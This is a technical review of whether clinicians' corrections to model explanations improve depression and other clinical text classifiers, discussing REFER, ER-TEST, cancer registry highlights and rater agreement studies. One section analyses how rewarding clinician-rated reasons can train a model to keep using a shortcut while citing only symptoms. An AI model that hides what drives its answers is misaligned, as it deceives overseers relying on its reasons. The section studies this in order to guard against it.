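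The 2021 scores that Eilertsen and colleagues reprint include a small test like Ferreira and colleagues'. Mathew and others had guided the attention of an older type of network, and they explained its outputs with both attention and LIME, which was not used in training. Word-level agreement with the annotators, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.369 to 0.506 for attention but only from 0.386 to 0.407 for LIME. For BERT, the LIME score fell slightly, from 0.468 to 0.452. The film-review results show the same pattern: where guidance worked at all, scores rose a lot for the guided method and very little for the other.

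REFER, a system by Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, has the more impressive figures. It trains two models together. One selects the most important words in a text, and the other assigns the label. Its loss has four parts:

total loss = classification loss + α₁ × comprehensiveness loss + α₂ × sufficiency loss + α₃ × disagreement with human highlights

The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. With the three extra terms, word-level agreement with human highlights rose from 0.25 to 0.79. Sufficiency improved from 0.205 to 0.059 (lower is better) and comprehensiveness from 0.243 to 0.329 (higher is better), while accuracy stayed at about 90%.

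The measure of faithfulness was not independent in this case, because the researchers trained the system to improve the same two quantities they then reported. The scores still have some meaning, since a clinician might reasonably want a depression classifier to lose confidence when the symptom clauses are removed. But a model trained on texts with missing words can also learn to treat those texts differently. It could lower its confidence whenever a sentence looks incomplete, which would improve its comprehensiveness score even if it processed complete posts as before.

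One of REFER's own tests suggests that better faithfulness scores don't necessarily mean a model relies less on shortcuts. The test used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that take shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences with the same words must agree. With the extra training, sufficiency, a measure of how faithful the explanations are, improved from 0.305 to 0.071 (lower is better), but accuracy fell slightly, from 67.1% to 66.1%.

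Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also trained a version without the two faithfulness terms, and it still scored higher on faithfulness than competing systems. This is better evidence because that version was not trained on the measure. However, A2R, an earlier system that also selects words and then predicts from them, did well under the same conditions. The high scores may therefore be due more to this shared design than to the human highlights.

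REFER's explanations were less faithful when its label was wrong, which is when a reviewer would most need them. Sufficiency, for which lower is better, averaged 0.157 when the label was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. The words selected for wrong labels still matched the human highlights fairly well (0.70, compared with 0.80 for right labels).

### Changing what the model reads

The penalties in these studies affect the explanation directly and the decision only indirectly. A developer can also use the same human marks to change the training examples. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared the two approaches on images, where they could control the shortcut. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a clue to the type of garment: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole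 picture. In the most extreme version, the clue matched the garment in 95% of the training pictures.

Two of their methods penalised attributions that fell outside the garment or failed to match its shape. Another trained the classifier on extra pictures that showed the garment alone. To see what each classifier relied on, they tested it on pictures that contained only the garment and on pictures that contained only the clue, then took the difference in accuracy:

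Φ = accuracy on garment alone − accuracy on clue alone

This measure needs no explanation method. Training on the garment alone shifted the model towards the garment most reliably. It also raised accuracy on pictures where the clue no longer helped, by up to 4.8 percentage points averaged over the test conditions. The penalties raised the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 points but accuracy by at most 1.6. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on those same test pictures, so the accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated.

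The penalties acted on gradients, and the gains in plausibility carried over mainly to other gradient-based explanation methods. The gains were weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the picture. Ferreira and colleagues found a stronger form of this pattern in text.

In one condition with the coloured square, combining all the methods made the classifier more accurate and less dependent on the square, and made its explanations more plausible. But the explanations also became less faithful, as measured by altering parts of the picture in order of their attribution. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations shifted towards the garment more than the classifier did. The original explanations had been faithful because they pointed to the square. A study of depression classifiers could easily get the same result, so it would need to report what the classifier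 relies on separately from how faithful its explanations are.

The text equivalent of showing the garment alone would be training on "I can't sleep, nothing feels worth doing" with the rest of the post removed. As with other fragments, a clinician may not accept "depressed" as the right label for so little text. The approach also depends on separating the shortcut from the evidence. It worked well for the square but much less well for the tint, which also covered the garment. "My therapist says I'm not sleeping" is more like the tinted picture, because the symptom and the shortcut are in the same clause.

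### When the model writes its reasons

Training can teach a model that writes its reasons to leave one out. Suppose a developer rewards a language model for correct labels and for reasons that clinicians rate highly. The model currently uses "therapist" and says so. The total reward is the share of correct labels plus the average rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Behaviour after training | Correct labels | Rating of reasons | Total |
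|---|---|---|---|
| Uses "therapist" and mentions it | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Stops using "therapist" | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| Uses "therapist" but cites only symptoms | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 |

The figures are invented, but their ordering follows from the set-up. As long as the shortcut predicts the training labels, a model loses accuracy by giving it up but loses nothing by leaving it out of the explanation. Clinicians' ratings can't distinguish the last two rows, but adding posts where the shortcut fails would help, because it changes the first column.

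Training on ratings would also remove the warning a clinician gets from the explanation in the first row. More generally, optimising a model's stated reasoning can make it less informative about how the model reaches its answers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes keeping automated graders from seeing that reasoning during training.

A developer of a mental-health model could take a similar precaution by using clinicians' ratings to find faults and decide what data to collect, but not as part of the reward. The explanations would then stay less polished. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, a 2025 paper on training attention, makes the opposing case that explanations computed after the fact can be faithful but are not guaranteed to seem plausible to users. A clinic that needs explanations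 its staff can read could add a separate step that rewrites the model's reasons, provided it keeps the originals for checking.

### The test a mental-health study would need

No published mental-health study appears to have retrained a model on clinicians' corrections and then measured faithfulness with a method not used in training. The relevant work is scattered, so such a study may exist. The closest studies ask people to judge the explanations, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

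*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), for example, uses "faithfulness" to mean faithfulness to the patient's words. The researchers divided a Llama model's explanations for 50 transcripts into 359 claims. Three graduate students read the transcripts and judged whether the patient's words supported each claim and whether the model had drawn the right inference. This method catches invented symptoms well but, like the automatic check of CHiRPE's narratives, it doesn't show how the model reached its score.

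*MLlm-DR* (2025) reports that assessors with mental-health training fully agreed with 77% of a model's reasons on one set of depression interviews and 64% on another. The second set extends the collection in which Ellie asks the questions. The assessors' agreement doesn't rule out the possibility that the model relied on her questions rather than the participants' answers.

*Does Rationale Quality Matter?* (2025) is closer to explanation correction because it selects a larger model's explanations for training based on their quality. Two experts in clinical psychology rated explanations from 0 to 3 for consistency, reliability and professionalism. The top score for consistency requires an explanation to match the label perfectly, regardless of what the label was based on.

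A proper test would compare two versions of a classifier, one trained with the clinicians' corrections and one trained on the same posts and labels without them. Each version would need several runs, as in the film-review study, so that ordinary variation between runs was not mistaken for an effect of the corrections. If the corrections were applied to the model's attention, the researchers could compare the versions using LIME or DecompX, or change the posts and see how each version's predictions changed.

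For the invented post, researchers might replace "therapist" with "landlord". Suppose the uncorrected classifier gives "depressed" a probability of 0.90 for the original post and 0.60 for the altered one, and training then reduces the attention on "therapist" from 0.35 to 0.05. If the replacement still lowers the probability by about 0.30, the correction has changed the explanation but not how much the classifier relies on the word. If the替replacement now lowers it by only 0.05, the classifier does rely less on the word. The researchers would need a different test if the training had consisted of such replacements, as it does in CAIPI.

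Replacing one word would not show whether the classifier had started relying on "meds" or "appointment" instead. To test this, the researchers could adapt Dembinsky and colleagues' measure and ask clinicians to write two sets of posts, one describing symptoms with no mention of treatment and the other describing routine treatment with no symptoms. A classifier that had learned from the corrections should flag more of the first set and fewer of the second.

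The study would also need a third version of the classifier, trained on randomly placed highlights. Dembinsky and colleagues propose something similar for future work, to test how far training can change an explanation without changing the model's behaviour. Comparing this version with the one trained on clinicians' highlights would also show whether the clinicians' choices mattered. In the film-review study, attention guidance slightly improved results on new data without making the model rely more on the marked words, so some of the improvement might have occurred whichever words people had marked.

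## Whether corrected models do better on new data

The fourth premise is that a classifier does better on new data once it relies on evidence clinicians approve of. New data here means out-of-distribution data, from another platform, clinic or population. Held-out posts from the same source as the training posts don't count, because they contain the same shortcuts.

Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can move in opposite directions. Suppose that half the posts on each of two platforms come from depressed writers. One classifier labels a post "depressed" if it mentions treatment, and another does so if it mentions a symptom. The figures are invented:

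| | Original platform | New platform |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed writers who mention treatment | 80% | 30% |
| Other writers who mention treatment | 10% | 10% |
| **Accuracy of the treatment classifier** | **85%** | **60%** |
| Depressed writers who mention a symptom | 75% | 75% |
| Other writers who mention a symptom | 20% | 20% |
| **Accuracy of the symptom classifier** | **77.5%** | **77.5%** |

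The second classifier scores 7.5 points lower than the first on the original platform and 17.5 points higher on the new one. If people on the new platform mentioned treatment as often as people on the original, the second classifier would score 7.5 points lower there too. So data from a new source tests the premise only if the shortcut works less well there. For the DAIC-WOZ classifiers that used Ellie's questions, such data would come from interviews in which everyone gets the same questions.

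### Gains on unfamiliar reviews

The most favourable evidence comes from general text. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared 18 forms of explanation regularisation, combining three ways of computing attributions with six ways of measuring their distance from human rationales. For one task, they trained a language model on short film reviews (SST) and tested it on Amazon, Yelp and full-length film reviews. For the other, judging whether one sentence implies another, as in the REFER study, they trained the model on one collection of sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and tested it on another (MNLI). They ran each version three times.

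The table shows accuracy for the reviews and F1 × 100 for the sentence pairs. It includes some of the best and worst of the 18 versions.

| Training | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input × gradient, average gap | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Attention, average gap | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
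| Input × gradient, ranking only | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Learned explainer, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

"Ranking only" means the penalty disappears once every marked word scores higher than every unmarked one. The learned explainer is a trained component that scores the words. Joshi and colleagues did not train it to be faithful, and they think this may explain its poor results.

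On familiar reviews, all 18 versions scored within 0.7 points of the unguided model. On Movies, they ranged from 74.7% to 96.7%, or from 15 points below the unguided model to nearly 7 points above it. A developer who looked only at the familiar scores couldn't have told which versions would beat the unguided model on Movies.

Joshi and colleagues describe improvements like those in the second row as statistically significant, but their printed means and standard deviations don't support this for the reviews. The unguided model's three scores on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With so much variation, the paper's named test gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the rise from 89.8 to 95.5. The evidence is stronger for the sentence pairs, where the ranking version's 9-point gain is significant under the same test. That version also gained about 3 points on familiar pairs, so "little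 effect on familiar data" describes the reviews better than the pairs.

The guided version's scores on Movies varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Part of the average gain may therefore come from avoiding an occasional bad run, as Ferreira and colleagues later concluded about attention guidance on similar reviews. Joshi and colleagues left measures of faithfulness to future work, so their results can't show that the model became more accurate because it used better evidence.

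They also tested the models on contrast sets, which contain real texts alongside versions edited to change the meaning. For depression, an original and its edited version might be "I can't sleep" and "I can finally sleep". A model passes only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. On film reviews from another collection, the unguided model passed 73.9% of the time and the version in the second row passed 81.5%. On sentence pairs, the same kind of guidance made almost no difference (16.8% without it and 17.5% with it).

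### Word lists and partial sets of rationales

Much of the case for asking clinicians to mark the evidence in each text rests on the value of their judgement about that text. Joshi and colleagues tested an automatic substitute, using software to mark every word or phrase in the training sentences that appeared on a list of about 170,000 with known positive or negative associations. With the guidance in the table's second row, the model then scored 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on Movies, about the same as with rationales for individual sentences. Training with individual rationales gave better results on artificial sentences that test particular skills, such as handling negation or typing errors.

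A comparable list for depression could contain common descriptions of the nine DSM-5 symptoms. If the list improved a classifier as much as clinicians' corrections did, having clinicians read each post would have added nothing to accuracy. A study would need to test both to find out.

Another of their experiments is closer to striking out "therapist". Hate-speech classifiers often react to the names of social groups, such as "Muslim" or "gay", even in harmless posts. Joshi and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from a white-supremacist forum and used a list of group names as words to ignore. They then tested it on tweets and on posts from Gab, another social network. To measure the unwanted reaction, they calculated

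Σ_z |FPR_z − FPR|

Here FPR is the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags, and FPR_z is that rate among posts containing the group name *z*. A mental-health service could use the same measure to check whether its classifier wrongly flags people who aren't depressed more often when they mention a therapist.

Four of the five forms of guidance widened the gap on all three datasets, including the familiar one. Only the ranking form narrowed it, from 1.11 to 0.56 on the forum, from 1.64 to 0.92 on the tweets and from 1.09 to 0.59 on Gab. It also raised accuracy on Gab from 89.4% to 92.8%, but no form significantly raised accuracy on the tweets. The other four probably did badly because their targets treated every word that wasn't on the list as important, so most of the penalty concerned words that nobody had judged. The same problem might arise if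 a clinician strikes out two words from a post and the software treats the remaining ten as approved.

Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of training sentences with rationales. A service that has corrected only some of its posts would want to know whether a partial set helps. These are the accuracy figures for Movies, under the second-row guidance:

| Sentences with rationales | Chosen at random | Chosen where the model was least confident | Chosen where even the top attribution scores were low |
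|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| 5% (about 350) | 92.4 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| 15% | 86.2 | 83.7 | 95.3 |
| 50% | 89.8 | 76.7 | 93.5 |
| All | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

With all three selection methods, rationales for half the sentences worked worse than rationales for a twentieth of them. At 50%, choosing the cases the model was least confident about, the usual approach in active learning, gave the worst result of all and cut accuracy on familiar reviews to 87.1%. The 76.7% figure had a standard deviation of 19 points, so some runs must have gone very badly. The last column suggests that a few hundred well-chosen corrections can be enough, but a developer could not assume that accuracy would improve steadily with more.

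### Learning from written explanations

A larger and more recent test used models that write their reasons in sentences. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to produce a label followed by an explanation. The training examples came either from e-SNLI, which has human-written explanations, or from e-FEVER, a fact-checking collection with explanations written by GPT-3. Yang and colleagues trained 704 versions and tested them on 19 new datasets, which covered sentence pairs, fact-checking and the detection of false statements in machine-written summaries.

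Again, familiar scores were a poor guide. The table compares two versions of OLMo, each trained on 128 examples per label:

| Training source | F1 on familiar data | F1 on new data |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (explanations by people) | 82.8 | 54.3 |
| e-FEVER (explanations by GPT-3) | 58.9 | 59.9 |

The version that looked much worse on data from its own source did better on data from elsewhere, even though an automatic judge had given its training explanations a lower average rating (0.39, compared with 0.67). This doesn't mean that poor explanations help, because the two collections also differ in subject matter, text length and task difficulty.

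Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by removing training examples whose explanations an automatic judge rated unacceptable, then choosing among the rest as before. With the filter, the models' own explanations got better ratings, but their accuracy in labelling new data changed only slightly. This fits the concern that fine-tuning on checked explanations may improve a model's explanations without much changing its decisions. The experiments compare different sources, numbers and selections of explained examples, so they can't show how much the explanations helped beyond the labels alone.

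Models trained on 64 or 128 examples per label often did about as well on new data as models trained on a whole collection, which is encouraging for a service with few annotators. Crowdworkers gave the explanations of one T5 version trained on 64 examples per label an average of 0.68 out of 1, the same score as the version trained on all of e-SNLI. But OLMo's rating dropped from 0.64 to 0.41 when it was trained on all of e-SNLI. Yang and colleagues suggest that the long training on one source made OLMo lose more general abilities. They also point out that T5 had already been trained on similar tasks before they fine-tuned it, so it had less to gain from the new examples.

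The crowdworkers rated explanations only for cases that the model had labelled correctly, so their scores are weak evidence about the explanations that clinicians would most need to correct. The automatic judge gave its lowest ratings on the summary datasets, where the model read the longest documents, and clinical notes and interview transcripts can be even longer.

### Corrections in cancer registries

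If annotators' time is limited, a developer has to choose between asking them to mark the evidence for existing labels and asking for more labels. Joshi and colleagues timed 178 crowdworkers on short film reviews. A label took 141 seconds on average, marking the evidence for a known label took 110, and doing both took 263. They concluded that, starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, half an hour spent marking evidence improved results on new data as much as 24 hours spent on more labels.

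Half an hour was enough for only 16 rationales, and the results vary too much to support such a precise comparison. In the film-review contrast test, for example, the pass rate fell from 71.8% to 68.2% when four labelled sentences were added to the 1,000, and four sentences are very unlikely to have caused that drop. With 48 hours, the pass rate was 77.1% for extra labels, 78.7% for extra sentences with both labels and rationales, and 73.4% for rationales alone.

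The closest clinical test of the fourth premise is *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which compares highlights with labels on a far larger scale, using cancer records. The researchers trained models to read a pathology report and identify which of 69 body sites the cancer began in. The reports came from registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. Registry software had coded some reports automatically, and specialists reviewed about a tenth of those. When a specialist disagreed with the software's first choice, they entered the right site and highlighted the words in the report that supported it.

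These highlights therefore began as corrections that experts made in the course of their work. But the specialists were correcting wrong labels, whereas the clinician in the running example corrects the reason for a correct label. The specialists marked sound evidence but didn't strike out anything that the software had wrongly used. Metzner and colleagues then used the highlights to train new models rather than to repair the software that the specialists had corrected.

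Each highlight became a separate short training text with the same label as its report. The reports averaged 594 words and the highlights 14. This method suits cancer better than depression, because a phrase that names the breast can justify the label "breast" by itself.

Metzner and colleagues started with a training set of 87,252 reports and added either 96,679 highlights from those reports or, as a control, 96,679 more labelled reports with the same mix of cancer sites. They tested Clinical Longformer, a model already trained on medical text, both in its plain form and with an extra attention component for words and phrases. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the sites, so a rare cancer counts as much as a common one.

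| Training data | Plain model: accuracy | Plain model: macro F1 | Second model: accuracy | Second model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports and highlights | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and further reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

The plain model got about 66 more of the 22,012 test reports right with the highlights, and about 400 more right with the further reports. Metzner and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants better accuracy should put the effort into labelling more reports.

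For the second model, the choice between highlights and further reports matters less. Highlights gave about half the accuracy gain that further reports did, and raised macro F1 by 0.020, compared with 0.028 for further reports. The confidence intervals for the two macro F1 scores overlap, and they reflect only the size of the test set, not the variation between training runs, which the film-review studies found to be large.

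The comparison holds the number of items constant, but not the amount of text or work. If the further reports were about as long as the others, they contained over 40 times as many words as the highlights. Registrars also label cancer reports as part of their job, so getting more labels may take a researcher little extra work. In mental health, a sound label may require an interview, so marking the evidence in a post that already has a label could take less work than getting a new label. Metzner and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that collecting the label and the highlight together gives the best return. Highlighting can still add a lot of work, since the crowdworkers took nearly twice as long to do both tasks as to label alone.

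None of these scores measures performance on a new source, because all three registries contributed to both the training and test sets, though in different proportions. New Jersey supplied 83% of the training reports and 49% of the test reports. Training on New Jersey and testing on Utah would have matched the fourth premise more closely. The study is good evidence that highlights add little on familiar data, where Joshi and colleagues also found little effect using reviews. It does not show whether highlights would have helped on reports from a fourth state.

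Metzner and colleagues chose to use highlights as extra texts after a preliminary comparison in which, they report, this approach beat the alternatives. Their figures only partly support this. When they trained the plain model to predict which words a specialist had highlighted, macro F1 fell from 0.547 to 0.525. But when they used the highlights to steer an added attention layer, the model reached an accuracy of 0.897 and a macro F1 of 0.573, compared with 0.885 and 0.562 for the plain model with highlights as extra texts. They didn't test the added layer without the highlights, so the improvement may have come from the layer itself. The main results are therefore evidence about one way of using corrections, and attention supervision might have done better.

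They also checked whether the highlights made the model's explanations more plausible. In 2,446 test reports with highlights, they measured how far the words to which the second model gave the most attention overlapped with the words the specialists had highlighted. Overlap was highest for the model trained on reports and highlights. The model trained on further reports was statistically similar, although its overlap was lower in the part of the attention component that deals with phrases. So most of the small gain in plausibility was available without highlights. Like other comparisons of attention with experts' marks, this one doesn't show which words determined the label.

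### Experts' highlights on social media

The tweets that Zhong and colleagues studied are closer to the text that mental-health models process. The posts are short and informal, and a false alarm could harm a vulnerable young person, although the labels were aggression, loss and other rather than diagnoses. The researchers trained the same network with and without the experts' highlights, so the difference between the two versions shows what the highlights added to the labels. Each version combined the votes of five networks.

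| | Labels only | Labels and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for aggression | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| F1 averaged over the three labels | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| Predictions of aggression in which the most influential word was one the experts had highlighted | 50% | 69% |
| Altered tweets, out of 4,800, that changed to "aggression" | 131 | 80 |

For the third row, Zhong and colleagues hid each word in turn and measured how much the prediction weakened. The training had acted on attention, not on this measure, so the rise from 50% to 69% is evidence that the highlights changed what the model relied on. In the film-review experiment, by contrast, attention guidance changed little apart from the attention itself. The type of network may explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues used an older design with a single attention step just before the classification, so information from other words had fewer layers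 through which to reach the decision.

For the last row, they added a harmless word, such as "on" or "into", to each tweet at the point where it sounded most natural. They used six words, with 800 tweets for each, and the highlights reduced false alarms for all six. A comparable test for depression would add "my therapist" to posts by people who are well.

This is the best result for expert corrections among these studies, but Zhong and colleagues trained and tested on different parts of the same collection of 4,936 tweets. They describe the language as specific to the community they studied, so many of the highlighted words might not occur in tweets from another city. A model that learned to rely on those words could do worse there than one that relied on cruder signals.

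The comparison also doesn't show that the highlights had to come from experts. The experts had instructions to leave out words with little meaning, such as "on" and "lol", and the inserted words were of the same kind. A developer could use a list to teach a model to ignore such words. Zhong and colleagues considered removing "a" and "on", but rejected this because they suspected the classifier had other biases. They didn't train a version on a longer list of common words, or on highlights by people who knew nothing about the community. Either version would have shown how much the experts' knowledge contributed.

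None of these studies compares a classifier for depression, psychosis or suicide risk, with and without clinicians' corrections, on patients from another clinic.

### Why sound evidence may not help

A passage can justify a label to a specialist without containing all the information that a model can use. Metzner and colleagues tested this by training models on reports from which they had deleted the highlighted words. They then tested those models on complete reports:

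| Training text | Plain model: accuracy | Second model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reports | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| Reports without the highlighted words | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| Highlighted words only | 0.801 | 0.780 |

Deleting the specialists' highlighted evidence from the training texts barely changed accuracy, but macro F1 fell by 0.01 to 0.02, which suggests that the highlights mattered more for rare cancers. Presumably a pathology report contains several clues to the cancer's site, and the specialist needs to mark only one. Metzner and colleagues add that some of the remaining information may be spurious, such as a quirk of how the data was collected. Spurious information might not help at a new registry, but a test at the same registries can't separate it from the real clues.

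A 12-word post has less room for repetition, but its unmarked words can still be useful. Verb tense or a phrase such as "for about a month now" may help a model tell current depression from past depression, and a clinician asked for evidence of depression might not think to mark it. A strict penalty on unmarked words would suppress those clues too.

Incomplete highlights make this worse. About a sixth of the highlights in the pathology training data had only one or two words. A colleague can use such a highlight to find the right place in a report and read the rest, but when the highlight is used as a separate training text, the model receives it without the surrounding report.

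Weak highlights are hard to filter out. Metzner and colleagues kept only highlights with good sufficiency scores. A lenient threshold raised the plain model's macro F1 from 0.571 to 0.586. A strict one raised it only to 0.580, and the second model then did worse than with no filter. The strict threshold removed 5% of the highlights for breast cancer, by far the most common of the ten sites they examined closely, and 30% of those for pancreatic cancer. Metzner and colleagues think sufficiency improves with the number of examples because the model becomes more confident, not because the highlights are better. If so, the filter tends to discard evidence the model has yet to learn. In a depression dataset, it might keep "I feel depressed" but discard a less familiar description of the same symptom.

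A clinic is also likely to have far fewer than 96,679 corrections. To test the effect of a small number, Metzner and colleagues added 100, 500 or 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites to the full set of reports. The second model's macro F1 fell each time, from 0.597 to between 0.583 and 0.590. The plain model's macro F1 fell from 0.567 to 0.555 with 100 highlights per site and was almost unchanged with more. The researchers suggest that a small number of short texts may act as noise because a highlight looks different from a full report with the same label.

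Results for individual cancer sites were erratic. For kidney cancer, the plain model's F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.554 with 500 highlights, then fell to 0.432 with about twice as many. For thyroid cancer, it was 0 with 1,500 training reports and no highlights, and 0.226 after the first 100 highlights. A score of 0 after training on so many reports suggests that the training was unstable, so the highlights may not have caused all of these changes. Overall accuracy stayed within 0.002 of its starting value, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the changes at individual sites.

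## Whether clinicians agree on the right correction

The fifth premise is that clinicians make broadly the same corrections. If one clinician would strike out "meds" and another would keep it, the retrained classifier will depend partly on which of them reviewed the post.

### How researchers measure agreement

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which people who judge the same items independently reach the same judgement. The percentage of matching answers can be misleading, because two people will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

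κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Suppose two clinicians review 100 highlighted words and agree on 80. If each strikes out half of the words, Pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. If each strikes out 20 words, Pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.38, although they still agree on 80 words.

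For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Suppose one clinician rates three explanations 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5. They rank the explanations identically, but the usual ICC for a single rater is only 0.33 because the second clinician always rates two points higher. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

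Krippendorff's alpha compares how much ratings of the same item differ with how much ratings picked at random from the whole set differ. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the three explanations above. A negative value means that ratings of the same item differ more than randomly picked ratings do.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of disagreement among mental-health experts. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists trained together on the rating scales for 90 minutes. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

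| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
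| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Every figure for a single psychiatrist is poor by the usual convention. Disagreement also varied by subject. Ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the area of greatest disagreement, although in their figures disagreement was slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points.

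In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks. Expert A looked first for direct harm and was the most lenient, with an average rating of 4.19. Expert B (3.76) cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. Expert C (3.64) stressed cultural context and how little information a chatbot has about its user.

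The experts disagreed most on the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a reply states an AI system's limits. Expert C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

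Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that more training would not remove it. The boundaries scores support this well for Experts A and C, who each applied a clear rule and could explain it. The case is weaker for the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so their own consistency is unknown. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so it is also impossible to tell a clinical philosophy from a personal habit.

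The psychiatrists may also disagree less than the statistics suggest. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as one psychiatrist scoring high when others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when one rater is stricter than another by a constant amount, even if both rank the replies in the same order. The ICC for boundaries, though tiny, is above zero, which implies slight agreement about which replies were better. For the two harm factors, C's averages were above 4.7 out of 5, and ratings bunched that closely leave little real variation for an ICC to detect. The meaning of those averages is also unclear, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor in one place and as the most harmful in another.

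Differences in strictness between clinicians matter more for some forms of feedback than for others. When a clinician chooses the better of two explanations, as in training a reward model, a tendency to score everything low has no effect. But when clinicians decide whether each highlighted word is good enough to keep, a strict reviewer will strike out more words than a lenient one in every post.

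The psychiatrists were rating replies to a person in distress, which is a different task from correcting a rationale. They scored empathy, boundaries and encouragement, which don't apply to a list of highlighted words. They also had to imagine who would read each reply and what that person would do next, whereas a clinician checking a rationale has the relevant post on the screen. Their poor agreement figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often clinicians would disagree about "meds". The study's evidence that experienced clinicians can consistently apply different standards, even with the same briefing and rating scale, probably is relevant to rationales. It applies most directly where clinicians rate free-text explanations for overall quality.

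### Where agreement is higher

The annotators who wrote symptom summaries for the interviews with Ellie agreed much more closely. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* describes them as three clinically trained mental-health professionals, supervised by a licensed psychiatrist. Their kappas were 0.91 for a history of depression, 0.82 for symptoms, 0.79 for the likely causes of the symptoms and 0.93 for the recommended action.

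These figures probably describe agreement after a second attempt. When the three annotators first worked independently, the overall kappa was 0.71. They then redid the 9 of 47 interviews on which they had differed most, until they met the required standard, and kappa rose to 0.84. Each annotator also had the participant's own answers to the PHQ-8, which a clinician correcting a classifier may lack, and so knew which symptoms to look for. The recommended action was usually a stock sentence about seeing a professional if symptoms persisted, which probably made it easier to agree on. Even so, 0.71 on a first pass is far better than anything in the chatbot study, and finding passages that support a symptom is close to what the clinician does with the invented post. The lowest of the four kappas was for causes, the category in which the two clinicians in the running example disagree about the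 medication.

Annotators can also agree well on chatbot replies, depending on the behaviour they are coding. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 replies to people who were venting or asking for advice. They recorded whether each of nine behaviours was present and, if so, how strongly. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing the person and 0.69 for offering another way to see the situation, but only 0.40 for endorsing the person's own account of events. With so few replies, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

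Soothing overlaps with the empathy factor, on which the three psychiatrists had an ICC of 0.20. One likely reason for the difference is that Chi and colleagues asked what a reply did, whereas Jafari and colleagues asked how good it was. The annotators' shared training may also have helped. Clinical training seems to matter, because members of the public had ICCs of only 0.29, 0.27 and 0.08 using a simplified version of the same scheme.

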